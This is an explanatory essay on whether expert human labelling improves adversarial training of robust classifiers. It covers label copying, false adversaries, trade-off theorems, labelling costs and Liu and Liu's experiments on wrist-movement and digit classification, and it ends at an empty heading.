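# Human experts in the training of robust classifiers: what their guidance adds and what it costs

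## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the ways an expert can join the training

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters and programs that flag a suspicious mole in a photograph or a dangerous request to a chatbot. To build most classifiers, developers attach the correct class (the label) to each of many examples and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the labels. The classifier then usually works well on inputs that resemble the examples and less well on others. One remedy is to find inputs that it gets wrong, label them correctly and train on those too. Software can find these inputs and, with a shortcut, label them as well. Some researchers argue that human experts should still do part of this work because it makes the classifier safer and easier to explain.

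A robot arm might hand tools to a worker at an assembly bench while a camera tracks the worker's wrists. Many times a minute, a classifier labels the worker's movement as a reach towards the robot or as something else. If it misses a reach, the arm may swing into a hand. If it reports a reach that isn't happening, the arm stops unnecessarily, which is annoying but harmless. A classifier whose errors can cause harm is called a safety classifier, and the term also covers classifiers that screen another system's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it labels harmless. *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a system that updates its estimate while the arm is still moving, so that the robot can take up a safe posture early. In a demonstration on 15 computer-generated reaches, its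 accuracy ranged from 0.54 on one reach to 1.00 on several others.

If a recording gives three coordinates for each of two wrists at ten moments, the classifier's input is a list of sixty numbers, or one point in a sixty-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The correct boundary is where the answer of somebody who understood the task would change. Training is meant to fit the classifier's boundary to the correct one, but it uses only the labelled points, and between those points the classifier's boundary can end up almost anywhere.

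Recording more workers may not be enough to fill the gaps. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and even a new person introduces one. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor readings, compares performance on people who appear in the training data with performance on people who don't. Across datasets with 4 to 94 people, the drop in performance on new people was practically unrelated to the number of people in the dataset (a correlation of −0.07).

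Some errors come from spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in the world. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of boats, which tend to appear in front of a blue background, so a model can use the blue to recognise them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the label beyond the core part during training but not during deployment. If every recorded reach at the bench happened to be right-handed, "right hand moving" would be a spurious feature, and the model could fail on a left-handed worker. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out that a model relying on such a feature can be accurate on average and still do no better than guessing wherever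 the correlation is missing or reversed. It also proves that, in a small two-layer network, the spurious feature dominates the real one when the correlation is at its strongest. More right-handed recordings would not expose the problem, but a person who knows that handedness is irrelevant might spot it at once.

### Adversarial training and the copied label

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong. Often it's a normal input with a change too small for a person to notice. Such changes can matter to a robot even when nobody is attacking it. *Data Efficient Human Intention Prediction* (Liu and Liu, 2021) shows that sensor noise alone can pull a recorded wrist path away from the true one.

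Adversarial training is training on adversarial examples found against the current model, usually in repeated rounds. Around each training point, a program searches for the altered version on which the model does worst. The training then adjusts the model to get that version right, and the search starts again, since the adjusted model has new weak spots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a minimax problem, which in its common form reads:

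$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a training input, y its label, f the classifier with parameters θ, and δ the change to the input. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the worst loss within distance ε of the training point. A standard method takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimum is the training. The formula is appealing because it guarantees that no permitted attack can succeed if the loss stays small for every permitted change.

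The formula for adversarial training has only one label, y, so the altered input x + δ keeps the label of the original x. This is called label copying, and nobody checks that the label still applies. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial training as inserting adversarial examples "with their correct labels", which is accurate only if the copied label is correct.

A one-dimensional example shows how copying the label can go wrong. The robot's input is a single number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the hand has moved towards the arm. The correct boundary is at 0.60, with "assembling" below it and "reaching" above. A training point at 0.55 is labelled "assembling", and ε is 0.10, so the search may move it anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. The copied label is correct up to 0.60 but wrong between 0.60 and 0.65, which is a quarter of the range. If the classifier's confidence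 in "reaching" rises with the number, the loss against the label "assembling" is highest at 0.65, so the search tends to pick points in that quarter.

Now suppose the classifier's boundary is at 0.57. It classifies an input at 0.58 as "reaching" although the worker is still assembling. This input is a true adversary, because the alteration changed the classifier's output but not the correct label. Training on it with the copied label moves the boundary in the right direction. The classifier also labels an input at 0.62 as "reaching", but this input is a false adversary, because its correct label has changed to "reaching" too. Training on it with the copied label teaches the classifier a wrong output and moves the boundary towards 0.65, so that the robot misses real reaches. If someone labels both points correctly, training places the boundary between 0.58 and 0.62.

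The safe distance differs from point to point and from direction to direction, so choosing a smaller ε is not a general solution, although 0.05 would work in this example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that when the distance between inputs does not match the difference in their meaning, a small ε leaves the model oversensitive to harmless changes, while a large one makes it ignore changes that matter. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with the labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

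How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Liu and Liu accept that small changes can hardly alter the true label of most images, but argue that wrist paths are different because a slight change can turn one intention into another. The true label of an image can sometimes change too. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically certified to be 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They altered digits within that limit to change what people read. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the digits altered by a program and on 12% of those altered by hand. The result is weak evidence about tiny changes to photographs, because 0.4 is a generous limit and the researchers picked digits as the only image task with models robust to changes of any real size.

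A wrong label also seems to do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on spotting abnormal events in video, argues that adversarial training pushes a mislabelled example deeper into the wrong class. Some repairs are automated and need no expert. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes several methods that treat the copied labels as suspect, one of which blends the original label with a model's own prediction. But a model's prediction is a doubtful guide to the correct label in a region where the model had no data.

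### Five roles for a person

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, separate feedback on single cases from feedback on the domain as a whole, and trace how developers turn either into changes to the data, the loss or the parameters. A radiologist can label one scan, for instance, or can tell the developers which region of all such scans matters. For the training of robust classifiers, it helps to divide the work a little more finely, into five roles:

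1. Labelling points a machine has found. The program picks or generates inputs that the classifier finds hard, and the person supplies the label. When the program picks from a pool of unlabelled data, the usual name is active learning. The person doesn't need to know anything about the model, and typically learns nothing about it either.

2. Writing attacks. The person invents inputs that the classifier will get wrong. When people or programs do this on the owner's behalf to find a system's failures, it is called red teaming. The digits above show why one might want a human for it: at the 0.4 limit, the hand-made alterations changed what people read in 88% of cases and the automated ones in 37%. At a limit of 0.3 the advantage nearly vanished (26% against 21%).

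3. Editing examples. The person changes an existing input just enough that its class changes, which produces a counterfactual. Rewriting a favourable film review into an unfavourable one with most of the words intact is a typical case. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a classifier that screens requests to chatbots, uses a machine for this instead. For each subcategory of harmful request, the pipeline generates harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent.

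4. Correcting explanations. The person looks at why the classifier gave an answer and fixes the reason. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, describe an email sorter that displays the words behind each decision and lets the user raise or lower their weight. They note that explanations can also reveal a model that relies on watermarks in its training images, which standard accuracy tests easily miss.

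5. Writing the rules from which data are generated. The person writes down what belongs in each class, and a program produces the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which a language model generates training data from a written "constitution" of content categories. The rules have to be detailed to be of use. A heading such as "self-harm" doesn't place a boundary, since someone may mention the topic to encourage harm or to ask for help.

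Here, an expert is a person with the domain knowledge to give the correct label or reason, and a crowdworker is someone hired for general tasks. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reports that domain experts are often essential for legal text, while the pooled labels of non-experts can be highly reliable for simpler tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared experts, students, crowdworkers and language models on a harder version of that task. Expert annotation had the highest quality, but it was so scarce that one annotator supplied all the expert data, which covered only part of the work.

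Liu and Liu assume that their human labeller knows the true label, which is optimistic near a decision boundary. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, compared the judgements of medical crowd workers with those of three experienced dermatologists. The two groups agreed on 96% of the images about whether a picture was off-topic or a near duplicate, but on 67% about whether its label was wrong. The dermatologists didn't agree especially well with each other about wrong labels either, with an agreement score of about 0.42, below the usual threshold of 0.667 for reliable data. Telling a true adversary from a false one requires the same judgement about whether a label is wrong.

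All five roles belong to training, but they are easily confused with human review of individual decisions once the classifier is in use, because people call both "human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that computer scientists use the phrase for an annotator who answers a learning system's queries, while lawyers use it for a person in the chain of decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the mixed usage to separate traditions in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. A supervisor with a hand on a robot's stop button can prevent an injury today but doesn't change the decision boundary. An expert who labelled the training data last year can't stop the arm, and *Humanwashing* (2026) states that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight".

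Experts who review a classifier's decisions in use can also end up guiding its training. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, most of them made with simple tricks like cropping and blurring. The analysts' verdicts become guidance if the developers later train the detector on them.

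### The claim and the counterclaim

Liu and Liu argue that expert guidance makes a classifier's decision boundary safer, makes the classifier more explainable, and spares the designer from building data augmentation rules by hand. Data augmentation means adding altered or generated examples to the training data. In their method, iterative adversarial data augmentation, an expert labels points on the classifier's current boundary.

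Safety is the easiest part to test, if the test counts the right errors. A robot that always predicts that a person is reaching will never miss a reach, but it will also never do any work, so a lower false negative rate means little without the false alarm rate. The test also has to use new people and new situations, and compare expert guidance with the best automated method available, not just with ordinary training.

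Liu and Liu object that networks which generate new training data are hard to explain, and that this is a worry where safety is at stake. Expert labels help with this, since anyone can ask the expert why a certain movement counts as a reach. But the individual answers of a neural network trained on those labels may be as hard to explain as before. Of the five roles, only correcting explanations works directly on the reasons behind the classifier's answers.

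With hand-built rules, a designer who knows that rotating an image never changes its class can add rotated copies, each with the original label. Liu and Liu object that writing such rules takes strong domain knowledge and that a rule may suit only a few related tasks. This is fair, but their alternative also needs rules, because somebody still has to decide which changes are worth considering by choosing ε and the measure of distance. An expert who writes the rules for generating data is doing the work that is supposed to be saved, so this part of the claim can hold only for the other four roles.

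The counterclaim is that the demand on experts grows too fast. If a search returns one altered point for each of N training examples in each of R rounds, an expert can face up to N × R questions, and larger inputs leave more boundary to check. Liu and Liu report that their own method took significantly more training time and human effort than the alternatives. Money and time already limit the use of experts in ordinary labelling. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of people who manage such work, participants regarded experts as the gold standard, but seven said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

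## What theory says an expert's labels can add

The theoretical case for expert labels has three premises: an algorithm can find where a classifier changes its answer, determining where it should change requires knowledge of the task, and a distance limit ε is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Together they imply that training guided by ε alone will sometimes put the decision boundary in the wrong place, and that someone who knows the task could correct it.

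Algorithms can find the boundary where a network's answer changes. In *IADA* (iterative adversarial data augmentation), Liu and Liu (2021) use formal verification to calculate the nearest point on that boundary. This requires no knowledge of the task, and for small networks the solution can be exact. Exact solutions are harder to find for large networks. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, note that computing a network's exact accuracy under attack is NP-hard in general, so developers usually use approximate searches instead.

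The need for an expert's label depends on how an adversarial example is defined. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. An altered input counts as adversarial if the classifier's answer on it differs from its answer on the original, from the correct label of the original, or from the correct label of the altered input. Software can check the first definition with no labels and the second with existing labels. Only the third guarantees that the classifier is wrong, and it needs a new label for the altered input. The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and small changes never alter the correct class.

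However, the existing labels already contain some knowledge of the task, which can be used without any new ones. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, measure the distance from each training point to the nearest point with a different label, and copy the label no further than half that distance, so that copied regions with different labels can't overlap. They prove that if every input has one definite label, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training point becomes as accurate as one likes under this scheme, given enough data. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, though, and when data is sparse, the halfway point is only a guess at the correct boundary. If the nearest recorded reach to the assembling movement at 0.55 were at 0.95, the scheme would copy "assembling" up to 0.75, well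 past the correct boundary at 0.60.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

The premise about ε gets its best support from the argument of Tramèr and colleagues that a small ε leaves a classifier too sensitive to harmless changes, while a large one makes it too invariant, so that it keeps its answer although the correct class has changed. Standard adversarial training works only against excessive sensitivity. For an input x with correct class O(x), the dividing line between a small and a large ε is the smallest change that alters the class:

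$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\ \text{is a class other than}\ O(x)\}$$

In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by exactly the same distance as adding some random noise that leaves the bird clearly visible. Any ε large enough to include the noisy image therefore also includes the pineapple image.

A perfect measure of distance would place every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every input, because each would take the class of its nearest example. Finding a perfect measure is therefore as hard as finding the correct classifier. An imperfect measure could still be much better than counting pixel changes.

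Their digit experiments suggest that training for robustness can worsen excessive invariance, in which a network misses changes that alter how people read a digit. The researchers changed a limited number of pixels in each image so that people read a different digit. An ordinary network agreed with the new reading 80% of the time, while five networks built for robustness agreed between 27% and 58%. The sample was only several dozen digits, but agreement also fell steadily as the researchers trained networks against larger changes.

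These networks still do well on ordinary tests because they can use features that are robust but spurious. In the standard digit collection, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 fairly well and survives large alterations, although it has little to do with what makes an 8. A test of robustness won't expose such a feature because it is hard to attack. Tramèr and colleagues derive data augmentation as a remedy. If someone knows that a feature is irrelevant, developers can vary it at random in the training data. Small rotations and shifts brought their networks closer to human readings, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one. An expert can state this kind of knowledge as a rule, which can cover more inputs than the expert could label.

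### Whether wrong labels cause the loss of accuracy

Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while adversarial training reached 83.5% and 43.5%. Liu and Liu attribute this trade-off mainly to mixing true and false adversaries. If they're right, expert labels should remove most of the trade-off.

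The best-known proof of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). It uses an invented task in which every label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the correlation between each weak feature and the label, while hardly changing the strong feature.

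Now take any classifier that is right 99% of the time. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier can afford to be wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of the misleading ones. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is correct looks just like a misleading case from the other class. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of such inputs right, which caps its accuracy under attack at 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, then

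$$\text{accuracy under attack}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

More data can't lift this cap. However, the theorem is about a particular kind of task, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still states it only for some data distributions.

Whether wrong labels cause the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this example depends on who decides which label is correct. Judged by all its features, the attacked input now belongs to the other class, so it is a false adversary and an ideal labeller would relabel it. A person who could perceive only the strong feature would keep the original label. Training on that person's labels would give a robust classifier with 95% accuracy, and the trade-off would be real.

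*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) counts a change to an input as adversarial only if a reference labeller, such as a person, gives the original and the altered input the same class. The paper proves that if the labeller is as accurate as the data allow, the classifier with the best combination of accuracy and robustness is also the most accurate one, so there is no trade-off. If the altered input automatically keeps the original's label, the result still holds when inputs never lie within ε of the correct boundary. If some inputs lie that close under every optimal rule, putting enough weight on robustness lowers accuracy.

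This is the strongest mathematical support for Liu and Liu's explanation, but it assumes an unrestricted choice of classifiers, in effect unlimited data, and a very good labeller. Suggala and colleagues point out that the trade-off returns when the labeller is less than optimal, because the data and the labeller's answers then favour different classifiers. An expert with a consistent bias would have the same effect.

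With limited data, adding a correctly labeled example can increase a model's error. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number by giving each input coordinate a weight. Suppose the true weights on two coordinates are (1, 0), and the training data contain nothing about either, so the model starts with (0, 0). One point is then added at (1, 1) with the correct output, 1. Many weights fit this point, and a training method that favors small weights gives (½, ½). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. The average error rises if the second coordinate has more than three times the variance of the first.

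They also found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, as expected if a shortage of data were the cause. Their remedy, robust self-training, needs no expert. It trains the robust model to match an ordinary model's predictions on unlabelled data. They prove that this removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression when the labels contain no errors.

Yang and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that false adversaries cause most of the harm in photographs. The smallest distance they found between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. They prove that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust, and they blame the training methods for not finding it. Under attack, their adversarially trained network was about 50 percentage points more accurate on its training images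 than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved accuracy both with and without an attack in several of their tests.

A gap between existing images doesn't quite settle the matter, since an attack can create an image unlike any in the collection. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an attack on a very robust network that succeeded on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify these altered images, and the team judged 727 invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so these are probably false adversaries in the strict sense. Leaving out all 727 raised the network's accuracy under attack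 from 74% to 79%, compared with an estimated 96% for people. Bad labels therefore explain some of the network's shortfall under attack, but most of it has another cause.

Other work also points to more than one cause. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that copied labels act like random labelling errors, and uses this to explain why robustness on new data often gets worse late in training, which is a different problem from the loss of ordinary accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) attributes part of the lost accuracy to robust training memorising fewer of the mislabelled training examples. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, used an ordinary network's outputs to guide a robust one. On CIFAR-10 this raised ordinary accuracy from 86.8% to 88.2% and accuracy under attack from 52.9% to 57.6%, with no new human labels.

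The proofs show that false adversaries can cause a trade-off, as can other things, but they don't show that false adversaries are the main cause. Liu and Liu's explanation is more plausible for tasks whose classes lie close together, such as wrist movements, than for photographs. When classes are close together, the size of ε matters a great deal. Chowdhury and Urner construct a task in which setting ε slightly too large makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs.

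Correct labels don't guarantee robustness either. Diochnos and colleagues consider inputs that are random strings of n bits, and a classifier that is wrong on just 1% of them. They prove that for half of all inputs, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to reach an error. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. They check the classifier against the correct label of the altered string, so every error they count is a real one. Real images aren't random strings, but the result suggests that the few errors left after an expert's work could be close to almost all inputs.

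### Counting the questions

How many labels the learner needs is a separate question. Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) provides the standard framework for studying it. In a membership query, the learner picks any input and asks which class it belongs to. For the robot whose input is a single number, the learner could ask about 0.5 (answer: assembling), then 0.75 (reaching), then 0.625 (reaching), halving the remaining interval each time. After ten answers, it has located the boundary to within 1/1024. Randomly chosen points would require on the order of a thousand labels for the same precision.

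Binary search works this well only if there is exactly one boundary and every answer is correct. After a wrong answer, the search continues in the wrong half and never rechecks the half it discarded. If each of the ten answers had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 35% of the time. Asking several people each question reduces the risk but multiplies the work.

More dimensions are a much bigger problem. Suppose every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the learner wants a resolution of 0.01. In two dimensions the boundary is a curve, and the learner must locate it separately in each of 100 columns. In three dimensions it is a surface over 10,000 columns, and in d dimensions there are about 100^(d−1). This assumes that the boundary crosses each column once and that its height in one column reveals nothing about the next. Each column takes about seven labels. For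 the wrist recordings, with sixty numbers per input, the total is absurd, but it falls quickly under stronger assumptions:

| Assumption about the correct boundary | Boundary points to locate | Labels, at seven per point |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing per column, any shape | 10^118 | 7 × 10^118 |
| Smooth, with limited curvature | about 10^59 | about 7 × 10^59 |
| Depends on only 3 known directions, any shape | 10,000 | 70,000 |
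| Flat | 60 | 420 |
| Flat in terms of 10 features from a pretrained model | 10 | 70 |

These counts are rough and ignore constants, but they show which assumptions about the boundary reduce the number of points needed. Smoothness lets the learner fill in the boundary between well-spaced points, which halves the exponent but still leaves an impractically large number. Sixty points on a flat boundary in sixty dimensions determine it, so the count grows only in proportion to the dimension.

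Human movement may realistically have low-dimensional structure, because joints and muscles allow only certain paths, but this structure can leave a classifier open to attack. When data vary in only a few of many possible directions, many classifiers are equally accurate and differ only in how they treat the directions in which the data never vary. Suggala and colleagues prove that standard training on such data can produce a classifier that makes no ordinary errors but is open to attack on at least 95% of inputs. Labels for realistic movements wouldn't reveal this weakness, but requiring the classifier to ignore the directions in which the data never vary would fix it.

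A pretrained representation is a set of features that a model has already learned from other data, usually a much larger set. If the classes are easy to separate using those features, an expert may need to label only a few dozen cases. But if the features don't distinguish a reach for the robot from a reach for a nearby screwdriver, a classifier that uses only those features can't learn the difference, however many labels the expert provides. A small change to the input may still produce a large change in the features.

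Some tasks have no structure to exploit. Prach and Lampert construct tasks in which one tiny feature reveals the label, while the large features determine it through an arbitrary table. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the tiny feature. A robust one has to learn the table, since an attacker can erase the tiny feature. With 20 large features that are each +1 or −1, the table has about a million entries, and after 16,384 random examples the average accuracy under attack is still below 51%. Choosing freely which examples to label wouldn't help, because each label fills in one entry and gives no information about the rest. They find that more training data reliably improves robustness on standard image datasets, though they don't suggest that real tasks are as hard as the constructed ones.

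### Questions without answers, and data nobody foresaw

A learner that is free to choose any input may also choose one that means nothing to a person. Baum and Lang (1992) had people label images of handwritten characters that a learning algorithm had generated, and many of the images contained no recognisable character. Binary search between a 3 and a 5 can fail at its first question, because the image half-way between them may show no digit at all. Liu and Liu mention images that show two digits at once and wrist paths that no human arm could follow. They use several networks to judge whether a generated input is meaningful, and also send an input to the expert if it lies far enough from the original. This saves effort, but the networks may be least reliable on strange inputs.

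One can also let the expert say "I don't know", and Diochnos and colleagues point to several formal models of learning that allow this. The boundary then becomes a band of unclear cases, and a safety classifier needs a policy for them, such as stopping the arm. Alternatively, the learner can ask only about real recordings. These are nearly always meaningful, but the learner can then locate the boundary only as finely as the available recordings allow.

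Real recordings also come from a particular setting, and the classifier may be used in a different one. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner with labelled data from the first setting but only unlabelled data from the second. They show that the learner can fail even if each input has the same correct label in both settings. A guarantee of success also requires that the two sets of inputs be similar in a suitable sense, and that a single classifier of the chosen type work well in both settings. No training method can therefore guarantee robustness to every possible distribution shift.

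This theorem doesn't apply if an expert labels movements at the new factory, because the learner then has labels from the place where it will be used. It still applies if the expert only labels movements at the old factory, however carefully the expert chooses them. In advance, an expert can offer an assumption that connects the two factories, for instance that the hand a worker uses makes no difference. The theorem shows that the learner needs some such assumption, but not that the expert's is true.

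It is also not known whether repeated questions lead to the correct boundary. Liu and Liu expect their method to get there in the limit but leave the proof, which would need more assumptions than they state, for future work. Their search looks for the nearest change in the classifier's answer around points with known labels. Suppose that all the recorded reaches are right-handed and that the classifier labels every left-handed movement as assembling. The search would find no change of answer among the left-handed movements, so the expert may never get a question about them. The classifier could then match the correct boundary for right-handed workers and still miss every left-handed reach. A proof would have to rule this out by showing that the search can get from the training data to every part of the correct boundary. Because such a proof would concern only the limit, it still wouldn't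 establish whether the expert must answer 420 questions or 10^59.

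## Experiments in which people label the points where a classifier is weakest

Theory leaves open how much an expert's labels improve a real classifier. The most direct test is Liu and Liu's own. Their method, iterative adversarial data augmentation, interrupts ordinary training at intervals for a round of questions:

1. A verifier, meaning a program that can prove facts about a network's outputs, takes a labelled training point (the root). It calculates the nearest input, at most ε away, at which the network changes its answer.
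2. A scheduler checks how far this input lies from its root. If the distance is more than a threshold d, the input goes to the expert.
3. If the expert can label the input, it joins the training data permanently and becomes a root, so later searches can start from it.
4. If the scheduler doesn't ask, or the expert can't tell, the input gets a copy of the root's label. The program deletes all such points at the start of the next round.

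Each round begins with the original training points, starting with those where the smallest change alters the network's answer. Newly labelled points become roots, so the search can move outwards in steps. The limit ε applies to each step but not to the total distance.

In the example of the robot whose input is a single number, the correct boundary between "assembling" and "reaching" is 0.60. The training point is at 0.55, the network's boundary is at 0.57, ε is 0.10 and d is 0.01. The verifier returns 0.57. This is 0.02 from the root, so the expert sees it and answers "assembling". Retraining might then move the network's boundary to 0.64. The next search starts from 0.57 and finds 0.64, which the expert labels "reaching". The expert has now labeled a point on each side of 0.60, and further rounds can narrow the gap.

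The threshold d saves the expert some work, but it can cause labeling errors near the correct boundary. As roots collect there, more searches end within d of a root, so the program copies labels just where the class is about to change. With a root at 0.595 and the network's boundary at 0.602, it would copy "assembling" onto a movement that is already a reach. A small d keeps such errors small, but the expert has to answer more questions. On two of their tasks, Liu and Liu used this distance test alone, without the networks that judge whether a point is meaningful.

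### Results by task

Liu and Liu compared their method with ordinary training and with certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the loss within distance ε of each training point and assumes that the point's label holds throughout that region. The tasks were to sort points in a plane into two classes, to read handwritten digits, and to classify 0.3 seconds of a worker's wrist movements as assembling, retrieving, reaching or abnormal. The 2022 revision adds a task with images of handovers.

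| Task | Ordinary training | Certified training | With expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane, 500 examples, 50,000 epochs | 97.78% | 97.31% | 99.51% |
| Digits, 3,000 examples, 1,000 epochs | 87.60% | 88.30% | 89.60% |
| Digits, 500 examples, 3,000 epochs | 80.70% | 80.65% | 83.10% |
| Assembly movements, 5,000 epochs | 81.55% | 83.95% | 92.03% |
| Handover images | 86.53% | 87.73% | 90.93% |

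The largest gain is on assembly movements, as one would expect if false adversaries are common there. But comparing the methods at the end of a long training run, which gives a gain of 10.5 points, overstates the benefit. Ordinary training reached 85.92% after 1,000 epochs, slightly ahead of the expert-guided network at that point (85.48%), and then got worse as it overfitted. Anyone using ordinary training would try to stop near the peak. Comparing the best result of each method gives a gain of 6.1 points, which is still the largest in the table and may be the fairest single number for what the whole method added.

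This gain was measured on only one worker, though. The network learned from two recordings of that worker doing one task and was tested on a third. Liu and Liu justify their method by the expense of recording every kind of worker, so a test on someone new would have been more relevant.

On the digits, the method was 1.8 to 3.1 points more accurate than ordinary training in all six settings. Liu and Liu also measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest change in the network's prediction, counting it as zero when the prediction was already wrong. Their abstract reports that this distance rose by 107.4% over ordinary training, but that is the best of the six settings, and in another the rise was about 9%. Certified training achieved a larger distance in four of the six, as expected, since it optimises for distance directly. So the method's advantage on digits is mainly in accuracy.

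The first task has the best controls. Liu and Liu gave ordinary and certified training as many extra points as their method had collected, but chose them uniformly at random. With about 5,000 extra points, ordinary training improved from 97.78% to 98.99% and certified training reached 99.39%, compared with 99.51% for the expert-guided network. Random points therefore produced about 70% of the method's gain over ordinary training. Searching for weak points added the remaining half a percentage point, and its advantage over certified training with random points was only about a tenth of a percentage point.

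With fewer extra points, the method was sometimes less accurate than certified training with random points. With 1,000 starting examples and about 200 added points, the method reached 97.62%, while certified training with random points reached 98.01%. With 500 starting examples and equally brief training, the method reached 95.53%, compared with 95.69% for certified training with random points and 95.89% without them. These gaps are small, and each setting has one reported accuracy with no spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to tell a real difference from chance.

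This task also had no expert. The program that drew the correct boundary supplied the labels, so every label was right. The experiment therefore tests how much perfect labels help at well-chosen points, but it can't show what a person would contribute. For the assembly task, Liu and Liu don't report how reliably anyone can classify 0.3 seconds of wrist movement, or how many fragments their expert labelled.

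### The missing comparison

None of these controls isolates the expert's effect. The method differs from ordinary training in three ways: it uses more data, it chooses that data by searching for weak points, and a person checks the labels. Measuring the effect of the checking would require running the same search but copying every label instead of having a person check it. Liu and Liu point out that their method then becomes a kind of standard adversarial training, so this run would need only a different scheduler setting. The 2021 experiments don't include it. They also don't compare the method with ordinary automated adversarial training, and the comparison with certified training is no substitute because certified training is a stricter and often clumsier method.

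One result hints indirectly that checking matters. On the points in a plane, certified training failed completely at ε = 0.1, the distance that the expert-guided method used, and worked only when Liu and Liu reduced ε to 0.01. They blame false adversaries, which fits the theory. However, the two methods use ε differently. Certified training requires the same answer everywhere within ε, while the expert-guided method only limits its search to that distance. Certified training also uses an upper bound that overstates the danger, which could cause problems even without wrong labels.

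Liu and Liu also tracked what share of the points found by the verifier were true adversaries. The share was much higher for digits than for the other two tasks, so copied labels would usually have been right for digits and the experts had less to correct. Liu and Liu conclude that their method suits tasks with confusing boundaries and is optional for images. The gains fit this conclusion except in the task with points in a plane, which also had many false adversaries but showed a small gain because there was little room for improvement.

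Training took 5 to 7 times as long as the alternatives on the points in a plane, about 20 times as long on digits and about 100 times as long on assembly movements. On the two larger tasks, the verifier and the human labelling together used more than 85% of the time, with the verifier using more than the labelling. Some of that time went to passing data between two programming languages. For the points in a plane, Liu and Liu report that human labelling took the most time, which is odd because a program gave the labels. The timings are therefore a poor guide to how many hours an expert would need, but they do show that the computer's share of the work is slow too. An approximate search would be faster but might miss the nearest weak point.

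### Safer and easier to explain?

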